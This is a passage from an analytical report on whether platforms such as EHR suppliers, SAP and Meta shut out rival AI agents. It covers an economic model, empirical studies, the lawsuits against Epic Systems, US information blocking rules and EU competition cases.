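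The model has one supplier, identical rival developers, and customers who each choose an application based on quality, price and random differences in taste. The supplier first sets the price of access and the quality of service for itself and for its rivals. Quality covers speed, reliability, available features and how much text the AI model can handle at once. The rivals then decide whether to enter the market, and those that do choose how much to invest in their own applications. Each improvement in service costs the supplier more than the last. Besanson also adds a penalty if the supplier serves its rivals better than itself, since both normally rely on the same computers.

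Under these assumptions, the supplier gives its own application better service than its rivals' when:

α × m × S × (1 − S + s) > p × ρ × η ÷ q

- α is the share of an application's quality that depends on the AI model, as opposed to the developer's own work
- m is the supplier's profit on each sale of its own application
- S is the market share of the supplier's application, and s is that of each rival
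- p is the price a rival pays for access
- ρ is the probability that a rival enters the market, and η measures how strongly this depends on the quality of its access
- q is the quality of access that rivals receive

The left side represents the customers the supplier wins when its application is better than its rivals'. The right side represents the access fees it loses when poor service drives rivals away. A higher access price makes the supplier less inclined to discriminate, consistent with the fee-cap example. A larger η has the same effect, because poor service loses the supplier more fees when rivals can easily leave.

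A supplier can meet this condition without harming its rivals. The 1 − S term comes from the supplier improving its own service, and only the s term comes from making its rivals' service worse. If the supplier has 40% of the market and each rival has 3%, about 95% of the left side comes from improving its own service. A gap in quality could therefore result mostly from ordinary investment.

The model also treats the price of access as a flat charge for each rival. AI companies usually charge developers by use, so they earn more when a rival's application sells well. This gives them a stronger reason to serve rivals properly than the model implies. The assumption of a single supplier is also a poor fit for the market Besanson studies, where three large companies compete and, as the paper acknowledges, some software lets developers move between them. It fits hospitals better, since a scheduling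 agent can reach the calendar of a hospital that uses Epic Systems only through Epic. Developers can hardly abandon Epic, the largest EHR supplier, so in this market η is probably low and discrimination more tempting.

Besanson estimates how large the quality gap would be for several companies, on a scale from 0 to 1, and puts Google's at about 0.27. This figure doesn't follow from the formula. Besanson gives Google an α of 0.80 and an m of 0.40, and sets the cost parameter, which divides the result, at 1. Before subtracting lost fees, the formula then gives 0.32 multiplied by a term that can't exceed one half, whatever the market shares, so the gap can be at most 0.16. Besanson describes the estimates as illustrations, and many of the inputs are Besanson's own judgements. The model is useful for showing which conditions make discrimination more tempting, but not for measuring how much of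 it there is.

An incentive to shut out rivals is weak evidence that a platform will do so. Besanson rates Microsoft's ability to discriminate against rivals as high, because so many firms depend on its office software, yet in 2026 Microsoft let customers of its AI assistant, Copilot, choose models from Anthropic as well as OpenAI. Besanson attributes this to competition and pressure from regulators.

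The timing of a restriction can also matter. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026), a policy essay by Besanson and Celani, describes an "open early / closed late" pattern, in which a supplier offers generous access while developers are deciding what to build on, then tightens it once leaving has become expensive. In Besanson's formal version, which has the same main title, the supplier lowers the quality of service until developers are only just better off staying. Slack's 2025 API restrictions fit this pattern, since they came after companies such as Glean had built products on its data. But the same sequence would occur if a platform became worried about privacy only after outside companies had copied large amounts of data.

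### Evidence from online shops and app stores

There is little direct evidence on how often platforms shut out rivals' AI products or how much they gain by it. Economists have instead studied what happens when a platform starts competing with the companies that sell through it.

In *Competing with Complementors*, Zhu and Liu (2018) followed 163,853 products that only independent sellers offered on Amazon in June 2013. By April 2014, Amazon had begun selling about 3% of them (4,852) itself. It was more likely to choose products that sold well, had good reviews and cost little to ship. It tended to avoid products that required sellers to answer many customer questions, perhaps because it would have had to take over that work.

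Zhu and Liu matched each of these products with a similar one that Amazon had not started to sell. Amazon's entry lowered shipping costs by $1.84 on average and raised sales, while prices stayed about the same. Customers seem to have benefited, but independent sellers were six percentage points more likely to stop offering the product, and the number of products they sold on Amazon fell by 24% relative to unaffected sellers. Matching can't rule out differences that the data don't record, such as a product's future prospects.

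Amazon can gain by competing with its independent sellers, although the single-monopoly-profit argument might suggest that it has no need to because it already takes a percentage of each of their sales. Zhu and Liu point out that it sets these percentages for whole product categories and can't easily adjust them for each item. By selling the best products itself, Amazon can collect profits that a uniform fee would miss. EHR suppliers could have a similar reason to launch agents in the most successful areas, and they can see which outside applications their customers connect.

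Developers may react to the mere possibility of competition from a platform's owner. Wen and Zhu (2019), in *Threat of platform-owner entry and complementor responses*, studied Android, Google's operating system for phones. Because Google often followed Apple into new kinds of app, Wen and Zhu treated Apple's release of an iPhone app or feature as a sign that Google might soon do the same. They studied three cases: flashlights, podcasts and Guided Access, which restricts a phone to a single app. Compared with developers of other apps in the same categories, the threatened developers reduced innovation on the affected apps by 5.1%, raised those apps' prices by 1.8% and put more effort into other apps. Developers with popular apps, however, increased innovation on the threatened apps by 7.8%. The study covers only three cases, and abandoning a flashlight app costs a company much less than abandoning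 an agent it has spent years connecting to hospital systems.

Other studies found benefits for outside developers and sellers. *Does Platform Owner's Entry Crowd Out Innovation?* (Förderer et al., 2018) examined 6,620 apps around the launch of Google Photos in 2015 and found that developers of other photography apps innovated more. At the Chinese online retailer JD.com, independent sellers raised their prices by 1.2% and sold 4.8% more after the company introduced competing products, according to UCLA Anderson Review. A platform's product can attract new customers to a category, and some of them then buy from other sellers.

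*Sherlocking* (Leyden, 2026), the broadest of these studies, helps to explain the disagreement. It examined 22 cases between 2016 and 2021 in which Apple introduced a product that competed with apps in its own store, using similar apps in Google's store for comparison. The number of new competitors fell by about 22% on average, while existing apps were no more likely to leave. However, many markets showed no effect. Apps that differed clearly from Apple's product gained ratings and users, but the closest competitors did not.

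Leyden also found that other apps' prices rose about 12 times as much when Apple built a feature into the operating system as when it released a separate app. Users get a built-in feature without having to choose it, and outside developers responded by raising prices for the customers who still wanted something different. An EHR supplier's own agent resembles a built-in feature. Leyden concludes that regulators should examine particular cases rather than ban platforms from competing with the companies they host.

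These studies all concern consumer markets in which the platform mostly let its rivals stay. They show that competition from the platform can discourage outside companies, sometimes while benefiting customers. None of them shows how much a platform earns by refusing access, which is the subject of the worked example.

### How much AI hospitals get from their EHR supplier

Most American hospitals that use AI get at least some of it from their EHR supplier. In *Health Affairs*, Nong and colleagues (2025) analysed a 2023 American Hospital Association survey. MedTech Dive reports that about 65% of the hospitals, or 1,696, used AI or other predictive models connected to their EHR, for example to identify patients at risk of becoming seriously ill. Of these, 79% had models from their EHR supplier and 59% had them from other companies, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals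 don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*.

Using the next year's survey, the federal office for health information technology found that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI in 2024 (ASTP, 2025). Becker's Hospital Review's *Are hospitals actually using AI?* breaks that figure down by source.

| | 2023 survey | 2024 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals using predictive AI connected to their EHR | 65% | 71% |
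| Of these, hospitals using models from their EHR supplier | 79% | 80% |
| Of these, hospitals using models from other companies | 59% | 52% |

The share using other companies' models seems to have fallen, but this is weak evidence that EHR suppliers are displacing those models. The EHR suppliers' own share hardly changed. The two teams may also have handled the survey data differently, since ASTP puts overall use in 2023 at 66% rather than 65%, and hospitals that adopted AI more recently may have started with a single source.

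Generative AI, which produces text and other content, was less common. Becker's Hospital Review's *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025* reports that 31.5% of the 2,174 hospitals in a 2024 national survey used it within their EHR, and another 24.7% planned to within a year. Most hospitals could not yet buy agents that change records, so the figures mostly reflect the use of software that advises staff rather than software that acts.

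High use of the EHR supplier's AI does not by itself prove foreclosure. A hospital may choose the supplier's model because it already works with the record system, needs no separate contract or security review, and may cost little extra. Small hospitals often lack the staff to connect and test outside products. In the worked example, the hospital would end up with the platform's agent whether the platform had shut out a better one, the outside agent made too many mistakes, or the platform's agent was better. A survey of what hospitals use can't show which of these explanations is right.

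The figures don't rule out foreclosure either. About half of the hospitals with predictive AI used models from other companies, so EHR suppliers have not excluded everyone. But the survey covers only models already connected to the EHR, so it misses products that never obtained a connection. It also doesn't record what a connection cost or which functions it covered. A platform could allow outside models to predict which patients will miss an appointment but refuse the write access that an agent needs to rebook them.

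A change in access at one EHR supplier would provide better evidence. If a supplier launched its own scheduling agent or removed an API, researchers could compare the use of outside agents at its hospitals with their use at similar hospitals on other systems, much as Leyden compared Apple's store with Google's. A fall only at the supplier's hospitals would show that the change had reduced use. To tell whether this was foreclosure, researchers would also need to know whether the outside agents made more errors than the supplier's own, and whether the supplier required its own agent to meet the same conditions.

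## What have the disputes over electronic health records shown?

Lawsuits can uncover evidence that surveys of hospitals miss, because each side has to hand over internal documents. Since 2024, two software companies, the state of Texas and a group of disability lawyers have sued Epic Systems over its control of health records. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US competition law, is also investigating the company, according to Reuters. No court has yet found that Epic broke competition law, and only one judge is known to have ruled on whether any of the claims can proceed.

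| Dispute | Began | Product at issue | Latest reported stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particle Health v. Epic Systems, federal court in New York | September 2024 | Software that insurers use to collect medical records | Exchange of evidence, after the judge dismissed some claims in September 2025 |
| CureIS v. Epic Systems, federal court in California | May 2025 | Software for organisations that administer Medicare and Medicaid plans | Complaint filed |
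| Texas v. Epic Systems, state court in Tarrant County | December 2025 | EHR systems and the applications that connect to them | Epic Systems denied the claims in January 2026 and planned a motion to dismiss |
| American Association for Disability Justice v. Epic Systems, federal court in Texas | March 2026 | EHR systems and patient portals | Epic Systems filed a motion to dismiss in May 2026 |
| FTC inquiry | Reported in August 2026 | Access to data held in Epic Systems' software | Investigation |

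These disputes are mostly about who can read records and which products hospitals may buy. The plaintiffs describe methods that a platform could also use against an AI agent acting in a hospital's system, though none of the disputes centres on such an agent.

### Particle Health and the insurers' records

Particle Health is a New York startup that retrieves medical records in bulk. It claims that Epic Systems is monopolising the market for payer platforms, software that health insurers use to request, store and analyse large numbers of records. Epic released its own payer platform in 2021. In its complaint, Particle Health (2024) describes itself as the only company that has ever seriously competed with Epic in this market.

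The quarrel began over what counts as treatment. Hospitals exchange records through networks that mainly answer requests made for treating a patient, so insurers traditionally could not use them. Particle Health reasoned that some insurers now help to treat their members, for example by sending doctors personalised recommendations. Those insurers could request records for that purpose and afterwards use them for insurance work as well. According to the complaint, Epic Systems responded in 2024 with five kinds of conduct:

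- It cut off some of Particle Health's customers from records, and told them it would restore access if they stopped using Particle Health.
- It required a committee to approve each new Particle Health customer, so that a step that used to take at most two days often took more than a month.
- It told thousands of healthcare organisations that Particle Health posed privacy and security risks.
- It encouraged hundreds of hospitals to send Particle Health questions, which overloaded the small company.
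- It brought a formal dispute at Carequality, the nonprofit body that oversees one of the exchange networks, and used its influence there to get a favourable result.

Epic Systems calls the lawsuit baseless and says that Particle Health obtained confidential records under false pretences, which Particle Health denies. The worry is reasonable, because patients can't regain their privacy once a company has obtained their records by misstating its purpose. Epic Systems has also sued other companies over alleged misuse of records. Even by Particle Health's account, the Carequality dispute involved an accusation that three of its customers had mislabelled requests.

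In September 2025 Judge Naomi Reice Buchwald allowed Particle Health's central claims against Epic Systems to proceed. At this stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides whether the conduct they describe would be illegal. According to PYMNTS's *Judge Allows Antitrust Claims Against Epic Systems to Proceed* (2025), Buchwald found that restricting access to records, urging clients to leave and delaying new ones could amount to illegal exclusion. The surviving antitrust claims fall under Section 2 of the Sherman Act, which covers a single company's efforts to gain or keep a monopoly. They include monopoly leveraging, the use of power in one market to gain an advantage in another. A claim that Epic persuaded the analytics company XCures to end its contract with Particle also survived.

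The judge dismissed the claims under Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which covers agreements between separate parties, and under New York's Donnelly Act. The defamation and trade libel claims failed too. Because data security is a matter of public concern, Particle Health had to show "actual malice", meaning Epic Systems knew its statements were false or recklessly disregarded the truth. This standard makes it hard to sue a platform for warning its customers about a rival's security, even if the warning is wrong.

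Whether Epic Systems acted out of concern for privacy now depends on the evidence. Particle Health says it knows of only a few isolated cases in which another company's customers needed manual approval. If Epic Systems' files confirm this, it will have to explain why other firms that request patient records did not pose the same risk. The court could also ask whether suspending only the three accused customers would have been enough.

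### CureIS and the alleged "Epic-first Policy"

CureIS Healthcare, which sells software to managed care organisations that administer Medicare and Medicaid benefits, makes broader allegations against Epic Systems. According to *Lawsuit*, a report by Wisconsin's public radio network, WPR, CureIS alleges that an "Epic-first Policy" requires hospitals using Epic's EHR to use Epic's version of other products wherever one exists. CureIS also says that Epic falsely told customers it had, or would soon have, an equivalent to a competitor's product. It accuses Epic of pressing shared customers to end their contracts with CureIS, denying them access to their own data and misappropriating trade secrets.

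A false promise of this kind could harm a small developer even without any technical barrier. A hospital that expects its EHR supplier to release an equivalent product next year has little reason to buy and connect the developer's product now, and the developer may run out of money while the hospital waits. But suppliers often announce products early and miss their dates, so CureIS would need to show what Epic Systems' managers knew when they made the promises.

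Epic Systems replied that it believes in free competition and that customers are "in the best position to choose". The 2024 survey gives this some support, since about half of the hospitals with predictive AI used other companies' models. But the survey covered all EHR suppliers, so it can't show how Epic Systems treated CureIS or its customers.

### Texas and the price of access

Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton sued Epic Systems in December 2025 under the state's antitrust and consumer protection laws. According to a summary by the National Association of Attorneys General, Texas alleges that the company delays or denies competitors access to health records and charges penalty fees that keep customers from switching to rival applications. Texas also alleges that Epic Systems uses agreements with other employers to restrict where its current and former employees can work.

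The other half of the case concerns parents' access to their children's records. Texas says Epic Systems preconfigured its software to restrict that access and recommended the setting to hospitals. The Source on Healthcare's *State of Texas v. Epic Systems* suggests that parental access, more than market dominance, may be the state's main motive. The state wants civil penalties, damages and orders to restore competition, possibly including structural changes to the company.

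Epic Systems denied all the allegations in January 2026 and said it would ask the court to dismiss the case. It argues that each hospital runs its own copy of the software and decides who may see the records. This defence is plausible on parental access if hospitals can easily change the setting, although many organisations keep a supplier's defaults. It is weaker on fees and APIs, because hospitals do not set Epic Systems' prices.

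Epic says it provides more than 500 public APIs free and licenses others to over 1,300 companies, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic pushes back on Texas AG lawsuit*. It also says that in 2025 it charged more than 99% of API transactions at its three lowest price tiers, one of which is free, and none at the highest. These numbers make it unlikely that most developers pay extreme prices. But they count only transactions that took place, so they would leave out any developer that was deterred by the price. A few expensive transactions could also matter more to an AI agent than thousands of cheap lookups, if the expensive ones are those that change a record.

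### How large is Epic Systems' share?

Disability lawyers brought the class action in March 2026. The American Association for Disability Justice and other plaintiffs allege that Epic Systems uses its dominance in EHRs to keep patients' records split among MyChart portals, one for each health system. Patients who need their full history for a disability benefit claim have to log in to each portal, and outside companies struggle to combine the records for them. The Sequoia Project's *American Association for Disability Justice (AADJ) v. Epic Systems Corporation* lists the case as pending.

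According to Becker's Hospital Review, Epic Systems answers that healthcare providers, not the EHR supplier, are legally responsible for the records, and that antitrust law does not require it to design products that help competitors. It also notes that providers using its software exchanged 2.7 million records with the Social Security Administration in 2025. A working route therefore exists for many claims, but a patient whose records lie outside it would still have to collect them from each portal separately.

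Epic Systems' most general defence is that the plaintiffs put its market share at only about 40%, which it says is too low for a monopoly. The argument could matter in other cases, since the share depends heavily on what one counts:

| What is counted | Epic Systems' share | Who gives the figure |
|---|---|---|
| US acute care hospitals | 43.7% | KLAS Research |
| Beds in those hospitals | 56.9% | KLAS Research |
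| Health systems and academic medical systems | More than 60% | CureIS |
| US citizens with a record in the software | More than 90% | Texas |

The 90% figure shows how difficult it would be for an insurer or a health app to do without data from Epic Systems' customers, but it isn't a share of sales. A patient who has visited several hospitals can have records in several companies' systems, so the suppliers' figures could add up to far more than 100%. In an influential 1945 decision against the aluminium producer Alcoa, a federal appeals court considered 90% of a market enough for a monopoly, 60% doubtful and 33% too little. Courts can also infer monopoly power from direct evidence, such as a company's ability to raise prices or exclude rivals. Plaintiffs still have good reason to claim a narrower market, as Particle Health did with payer platforms.

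### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

Godoy (2026), in *Exclusive-FTC probes health records giant Epic Systems, sources say*, reported for Reuters that the FTC had opened an antitrust investigation into Epic Systems. Two unnamed sources said the agency had sent demands to other health technology companies, asking how Epic grants or withholds access to data. The FTC declined to comment. Epic called itself a leader in interoperability and denied any anticompetitive conduct.

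An FTC investigation does not establish a violation, and the agency closes many without bringing a case. The agency could still collect better evidence than any one plaintiff, because a single developer sees mainly its own delays and refusals, while the FTC can compare how long rivals and non-rivals waited and what Epic Systems charged each of them.

### The information blocking rule

Anyone who sues Epic Systems for monopolisation has to prove that Epic has, or is close to having, a monopoly. The information blocking rule under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 has no such requirement. It covers practices likely to interfere with access to, exchange of or use of electronic health information, unless an exception applies.

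The rule covers suppliers of federally certified health software, such as Epic Systems, along with health information networks and exchanges, and healthcare providers. A supplier breaks the rule if it knows, or should know, that a practice is likely to interfere. A provider breaks it only if it also knows that the practice is unreasonable. An outside developer has no duties under the rule if its product is not certified and it does not run an exchange.

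Electronic health information means, broadly, the electronic medical and billing records that a provider uses to make decisions about a patient. The rule can cover changing a record as well as reading it. In 2020 the federal health IT office, ONC, explained that "use" includes the ability to write information back to a system. It is less clear whether the rule covers a scheduling agent, because a free slot in a clinic's calendar contains no patient information and may fall outside the definition.

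The rule has ten exceptions. Those for privacy, for preventing harm and for protecting people involved in reproductive health care mostly concern the content of records. The others more often matter in a dispute over connecting software:

- **Security.** A restriction must address a specific security risk, and the supplier must apply it consistently and without discrimination.
- **Health IT performance.** A supplier may limit an application that is slowing down its system, but for no longer than necessary.
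- **Infeasibility.** A supplier may refuse a request that it cannot reasonably fulfil, or one that meets certain listed conditions.
- **Manner.** A supplier may sometimes provide the information in a different way from the one requested.
- **Fees and licensing.** A supplier may charge a reasonable profit margin and royalties, but may not set them according to whether the customer is a competitor.
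- **TEFCA manner.** A supplier may direct some requests through TEFCA, the government-backed national exchange framework, if both sides take part in it.

Deciding whether the security exception applies requires much the same comparison as testing Epic Systems' reasons in the Particle Health case. A supplier that imposes extra checks only on its rivals' customers would have trouble relying on the exception unless those customers posed a different risk. The exception does protect a supplier that excludes a careless developer under rules it applies to everyone.

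One condition of the infeasibility exception affects AI agents most directly. Since 2024 it has let a supplier refuse a third party that wants to modify health information, but the supplier can't rely on it when a hospital asks its own EHR supplier to allow the change. So an outside developer that asks Epic Systems for write access is in a weaker legal position than a hospital that asks on the developer's behalf.

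### Penalties and enforcement

Certified suppliers and networks face fines of up to $1 million per violation, and a hospital can lose most of a year's increase in its Medicare payment rates. The health department's inspector general has been able to fine suppliers since September 2023 but had not publicly fined any by the time the department announced a crackdown two years later.

The rule may have changed behaviour anyway. Olsen (2026) reported in *Fewer health information exchanges say they experience info blocking* that ONC thinks fewer companies may be obstructing the flow of health data, though some could be doing so frequently. Exchanges mostly move records between healthcare organisations, so their experience is weak evidence about developers seeking write access.

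A developer that believes an EHR supplier is breaking the rule can complain to the government, but it is less clear whether it can also sue. In the disability case, Epic Systems argues that individuals have no right to sue under the information blocking provisions. But in March 2025 a federal appeals court allowed a company to rely on them indirectly. Real Time Medical Systems analysed nursing home records using software that logged in to the EHR supplier PointClickCare's system with the homes' permission. When PointClickCare blocked the software, Real Time sued for unfair competition under Maryland law and used information blocking as evidence of unfairness. The court upheld a temporary order against PointClickCare because Real Time was likely to succeed. The order was not a final ruling, and other states' laws may not permit the same argument.

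### The deferred wording on AI

In December 2025 ONC proposed changes to the rule that would have helped outside AI systems. ONC was concerned that suppliers were misusing some exceptions against competitors, according to its fact sheet on the proposal, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*.

| Part of the rule | Current position | Proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions of "access" and "use" | No mention of automated software | Name automated means, including autonomous AI systems |
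| Requests to modify records | A supplier may refuse a third party, unless a hospital asks its own supplier | Remove this ground for refusal |
| Requests for unusual forms of access | A supplier may refuse after offering at least two alternatives, if it does not give many similar companies the same access | Narrow or remove this ground |
| Agreed terms | Terms that both sides accept escape the limits on fees and licensing | Exclude take-it-or-leave-it contracts, unconscionable terms and prices that are not at market rate |
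| TEFCA | A supplier may insist on the national framework in some cases | Remove the exception |

Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* quotes the proposed definition as covering automated means "including, without limitation, autonomous AI systems". The other changes might have mattered more. For example, the ground for refusing unusual forms of access depends on whether the supplier already gives *similar companies* the same access. A supplier that offered a function only to its own agent could apparently still refuse others on this ground, because its own agent is not another company.

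In October 2026, ONC finalised only part of the proposal, changing the certification programme but leaving the information blocking rule as it was. The final rule removes 14 of the 60 certification requirements, compared with the 34 ONC had proposed to remove (Vaidya, 2026, *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*). It also ends some duties to disclose how predictive AI works (Pennic, 2026, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*). The rule takes effect on 28 December 2026.

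Without the AI wording, a supplier that refused an agent merely because it was automated would still risk breaking the rule. ONC described the new words as emphasising what the definitions already include, and Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) adds that the agency had published official answers to questions about access by automated technologies. But the agent's developer would have to rely on the agency's interpretation instead of explicit wording in the rule.

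The EHR Association (2026), which represents suppliers, welcomed the delay and said that ONC had taken its concerns seriously. Its members have an interest in keeping their grounds for refusal. The condition on modifying records also has a safety argument behind it, because it lets the supplier wait until a hospital, which is responsible for the patients, asks for the connection.

But a hospital may be reluctant to press the supplier that runs most of its operations, and a startup may struggle to win a hospital's support before it can show a working product. Removing the condition would not have forced suppliers to accept dangerous agents, because the exceptions for security and preventing harm would have remained. To refuse an agent, a supplier would have needed a reason specific to that agent, which takes more work to provide but is harder to use as a pretext.

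### Epic Systems' agents and the connections planned for 2027

Epic Systems increasingly competes with the developers that depend on its software. In August 2025 it presented Emmie and two other AI assistants: Art, which helps clinicians prepare for visits and write notes, and Penny, which works on billing and insurance claims. It also announced its own tool, built with Microsoft technology, for drafting notes from a recorded conversation. Abridge and other companies already sold such tools to Epic's customers. Abridge had been the first member of a partnership programme that Epic set up in 2023.

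Epic Systems plans to support MCP in both directions in 2027. Outgoing connections will let an agent that a hospital builds in Epic's software call on outside products. Epic announced in October 2026 that developers could distribute ready-made connectors for this through Showroom, its catalogue of outside products, from March 2027. Incoming connections will let an outside agent call functions in the EHR. Deans reports that Antonia Papajani, who leads Epic's relations with outside firms, said the company would build both "at the same time", without naming a release month for the incoming kind.

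Outgoing connectors and incoming MCP connections are very different for an outside developer. Through an outgoing connector, the hospital's agent decides when to use the developer's product and what information to send it. That may suit a company that sells a tool for checking insurance coverage. A company whose product is itself an agent needs an incoming connection, since its agent has to start the task and carry it through. If the connectors arrive on time but incoming MCP is late or limited, Epic Systems will have opened its software mainly to products that work under agents built on its own platform.

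Howard said that Epic Systems can't be "the gatekeepers of every application". Papajani added that developers can use the company's public site, open.epic, without Epic's approval and don't have to join its directory of connected products. Papajani also made the fair point that anonymous complaints about access are hard to answer without details. Developers may want to stay anonymous because they need Epic's cooperation, but outsiders then can't check their claims.

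Howard's reply is right about the choice of application but doesn't address the choice of functions. Epic Systems will decide which functions are available through MCP, and this is the limit behind Keeler's comment that "MCP is just an API". The certification rules require the company to offer a standard API for reading records but not for changing them. ONC mentions MCP in the preamble to its October final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), and says it wants future standards to "move beyond read-only interactions", but this plan is not binding.

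Keeler also acknowledged that Epic Systems had improved its support programme for developers, but noted that some still worry about the agreement's intellectual property terms. Such terms matter more when the supplier may build a competing product.

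## What have self-preferencing and app-store cases decided?

The leading court decisions on access to platforms concern phones, search engines, games and telephone lines. None concerns an AI agent in a hospital or a power company, so a developer challenging an EHR supplier has to argue by analogy. The developer can allege a refusal to deal if the supplier won't connect its product or provide a function the product needs. If the supplier connects the product but treats its own better, the developer can allege self-preferencing.

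In the European Union, both complaints can fall under Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which forbids companies from abusing a dominant position. In the United States, they usually fall under Section 2 of the Sherman Act. Judges there have been much more reluctant to make a company help its rivals.

### Android Auto and the duty to connect

European law on refusing access to rivals long rested on *Bronner*, a 1998 case in which an Austrian newspaper publisher wanted to use a larger rival's home-delivery network. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, set a test that few companies could meet. The refusal had to be likely to eliminate all competition from the company asking for access, it had to lack an objective justification, and the network had to be indispensable, with no actual or potential substitute.

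In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the EU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-233/23* (2025) relaxed this test for digital platforms. The case concerned JuicePass, an app that the Italian energy company Enel launched in 2018 for finding and reserving car-charging stations. Enel asked Google to make the app work with Android Auto, which shows phone apps on a car's screen. Outside developers adapt their apps to Android Auto using templates that Google provides. Google refused, first because it had templates only for media and messaging apps, and later because of security concerns and the engineering time a new template would take. Italy's competition authority fined Google more than €102 million.

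The Court of Justice of the EU held that Enel did not have to show that Android Auto was indispensable to its charging app. Enel would have had difficulty showing this, since it managed more than 60% of Italy's charging stations and its app succeeded without the connection. The court explained that the strict *Bronner* test, which requires indispensability, protects a company's property and its incentive to invest in facilities for its own use. Google had opened Android Auto to outside developers from the start, so a duty to admit one more would not fundamentally change its business model. When a platform is open in this way, refusing access can be an abuse if access would make the outside product more attractive to consumers and the refusal could hinder competition.

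The court held that a platform may refuse an app if the connection would compromise the platform's security or integrity, or if it is technically impossible. The lack of a template does not in itself justify refusal. If neither ground applies, the platform must build the template within a reasonable period, and it may charge a fair fee that reflects the cost of development and gives it an appropriate benefit. The law firm Clifford Chance's *EU's highest court in Android Auto* (2025) adds that technical difficulty, limited resources and regulatory constraints can justify a delay if the platform proves them. Italy's Council of State substantially upheld the fine in October 2025, according to the law firm Bird & Bird.

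This reasoning would help the developer of a hospital scheduling agent in Europe. An EHR supplier that publishes APIs and connects hundreds of outside products has built its platform for others to use. If it offered no function for cancelling appointments, a court could treat the gap like Google's missing template and require the supplier to fill it in return for a fee. The developer would still have to prove that the supplier is dominant and that the agent competes, at least potentially, with something the supplier sells or could sell. Competition is easy to show if the supplier has its own scheduling agent.

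The limits of the judgment are less clear. Clifford Chance notes that the Italian court had asked whether a platform must modify its products or develop new ones, and that the Court of Justice avoided a general answer by limiting the duty to templates. A function that lets software alter a patient's record may be a much bigger change than a template for a car screen. The accepted grounds for refusal also concern the security and integrity of the platform, whereas an agent that books the wrong patient into a clinic harms the patient even when the software works perfectly. A supplier could argue that a record full of wrong entries has lost its integrity, but no court has ruled on that argument.

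### Google Shopping and favouring one's own product

In September 2024, the Court of Justice upheld a €2.42 billion fine that the European Commission had imposed on Google in 2017 for self-preferencing. Google displayed its own price-comparison service in prominent boxes with pictures at the top of its search results. It listed rival comparison services as plain links, and its ranking algorithms tended to push them down the page.

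The court held that whether a dominant company breaks the law by favouring its own product depends on the circumstances, and several counted against Google. Users mostly click on the first few results, and rival services got a large share of their visitors from Google and could not effectively replace them from other sources. The strict *Bronner* test did not apply, because the rivals already appeared on Google and were complaining about the terms.

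A developer would have a similar complaint if its agent had a slower or poorer connection than the platform's own agent, for example if it had to use SAP's data without the Knowledge Graph available to Joule. The developer would have to show that customers can't reach the same records another way and that the difference is likely to drive rivals out or hold them back. SAP could answer that withholding a new feature from competitors is ordinary competition. Google made a similar argument about the design of its results page, and lost largely because it used its control of search to promote a separate service.

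The Digital Markets Act makes the rule simpler for the companies it covers. Article 6(5) forbids a gatekeeper from ranking its own services above similar ones from others, and the Commission doesn't have to prove an effect on competition in each case. In July 2026 it fined Google's parent company EUR 460 million under this article (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission fined Alphabet EUR 460 million for self-preferencing on Google Search*). According to the trade publication PPC Land, the Commission found that Google had favoured nine of its own services, including a solitaire game. EHR suppliers are not designated gatekeepers, so the rule would not stop one from listing its own agent first in its catalogue.

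Making a product the default can also be abusive. In *Google Android* (July 2026), the Court of Justice of the EU upheld a fine of about €4.1 billion on Google for protecting its search engine, partly through agreements on which apps phone makers had to install. An EHR supplier that required hospitals to install its agent to get its record system might face a related claim. But the Commission had issued the fine in 2018, and few AI developers can wait eight years for a result.

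### WhatsApp's ban on rival assistants

The Commission acted faster when Meta shut rival AI assistants out of WhatsApp, its messaging service. OpenAI and others had offered assistants such as ChatGPT inside the app through the API that businesses use to connect their systems to WhatsApp. On 15 October 2025 Meta introduced terms that banned general-purpose assistants from the API, which left its own Meta AI as the only one in the app.

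Italy's competition authority responded first. It was already investigating how prominently WhatsApp displayed Meta AI, and in December 2025 it ordered Meta to suspend the new terms, according to its *A576* (2025). Meta objected that AI chatbots had strained systems it had not designed for them, according to Reuters' *Italy watchdog orders Meta to halt WhatsApp terms barring rival AI chatbots* (2025). In March 2026 Meta readmitted the assistants for a fee.

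In June 2026 the Commission ordered Meta to restore the earlier terms, including free access, within five working days. It used interim measures, which are temporary orders that apply during an investigation. The Commission can impose them if there appears at first sight to be an infringement and there is an urgent risk of serious and irreparable harm to competition. The European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026) states that Meta had refused access to infrastructure that it had developed for outsiders and previously kept open to them, and that the fee it later charged had, in practice, the same effect as the ban. This applies the reasoning of the Android Auto judgment to an AI product.

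Meta says the order lets some of the world's largest companies use a paid product for free, at the expense of the European businesses that pay for it. The objection has some force, since the Android Auto judgment allows a fair fee. But AI companies had paid nothing before October 2025, and a temporary order normally restores the previous position. Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition chief, called the fee unsustainable for competitors but gave no details (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*).

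The Commission later published its full decision, which rejected Meta's claims that rivals didn't need WhatsApp and that technical pressure justified excluding them, according to MLex's *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*. Extra traffic does strain WhatsApp's systems, but a limit on the number of messages would deal with that whichever company's assistant sent them.

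Meta appealed the order to the EU's General Court in August 2026, according to its lawyers, Slaughter and May. Another law firm, Steptoe, thinks Meta may deny that the matter was urgent or that the harm would be irreparable. The order lasts until the investigation ends or until June 2029, whichever comes first.

SAP's API policy resembles Meta's ban, since both single out AI systems and both companies cited system load. SAP's position is stronger because it offers outside agents several approved routes, and because an agent that posts a wrong payment does more damage than a chatbot that sends a bad reply.

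### The Digital Markets Act and AI on Android

Under Article 6(7) of the Digital Markets Act, a gatekeeper that controls an operating system or virtual assistant must give other companies free access to the same hardware and software features that its own services use. Unlike Article 102, this rule doesn't require proof of dominance or of harm in each case. The gatekeeper may take measures to protect the integrity of its system, but only if it justifies them and they are strictly necessary and proportionate.

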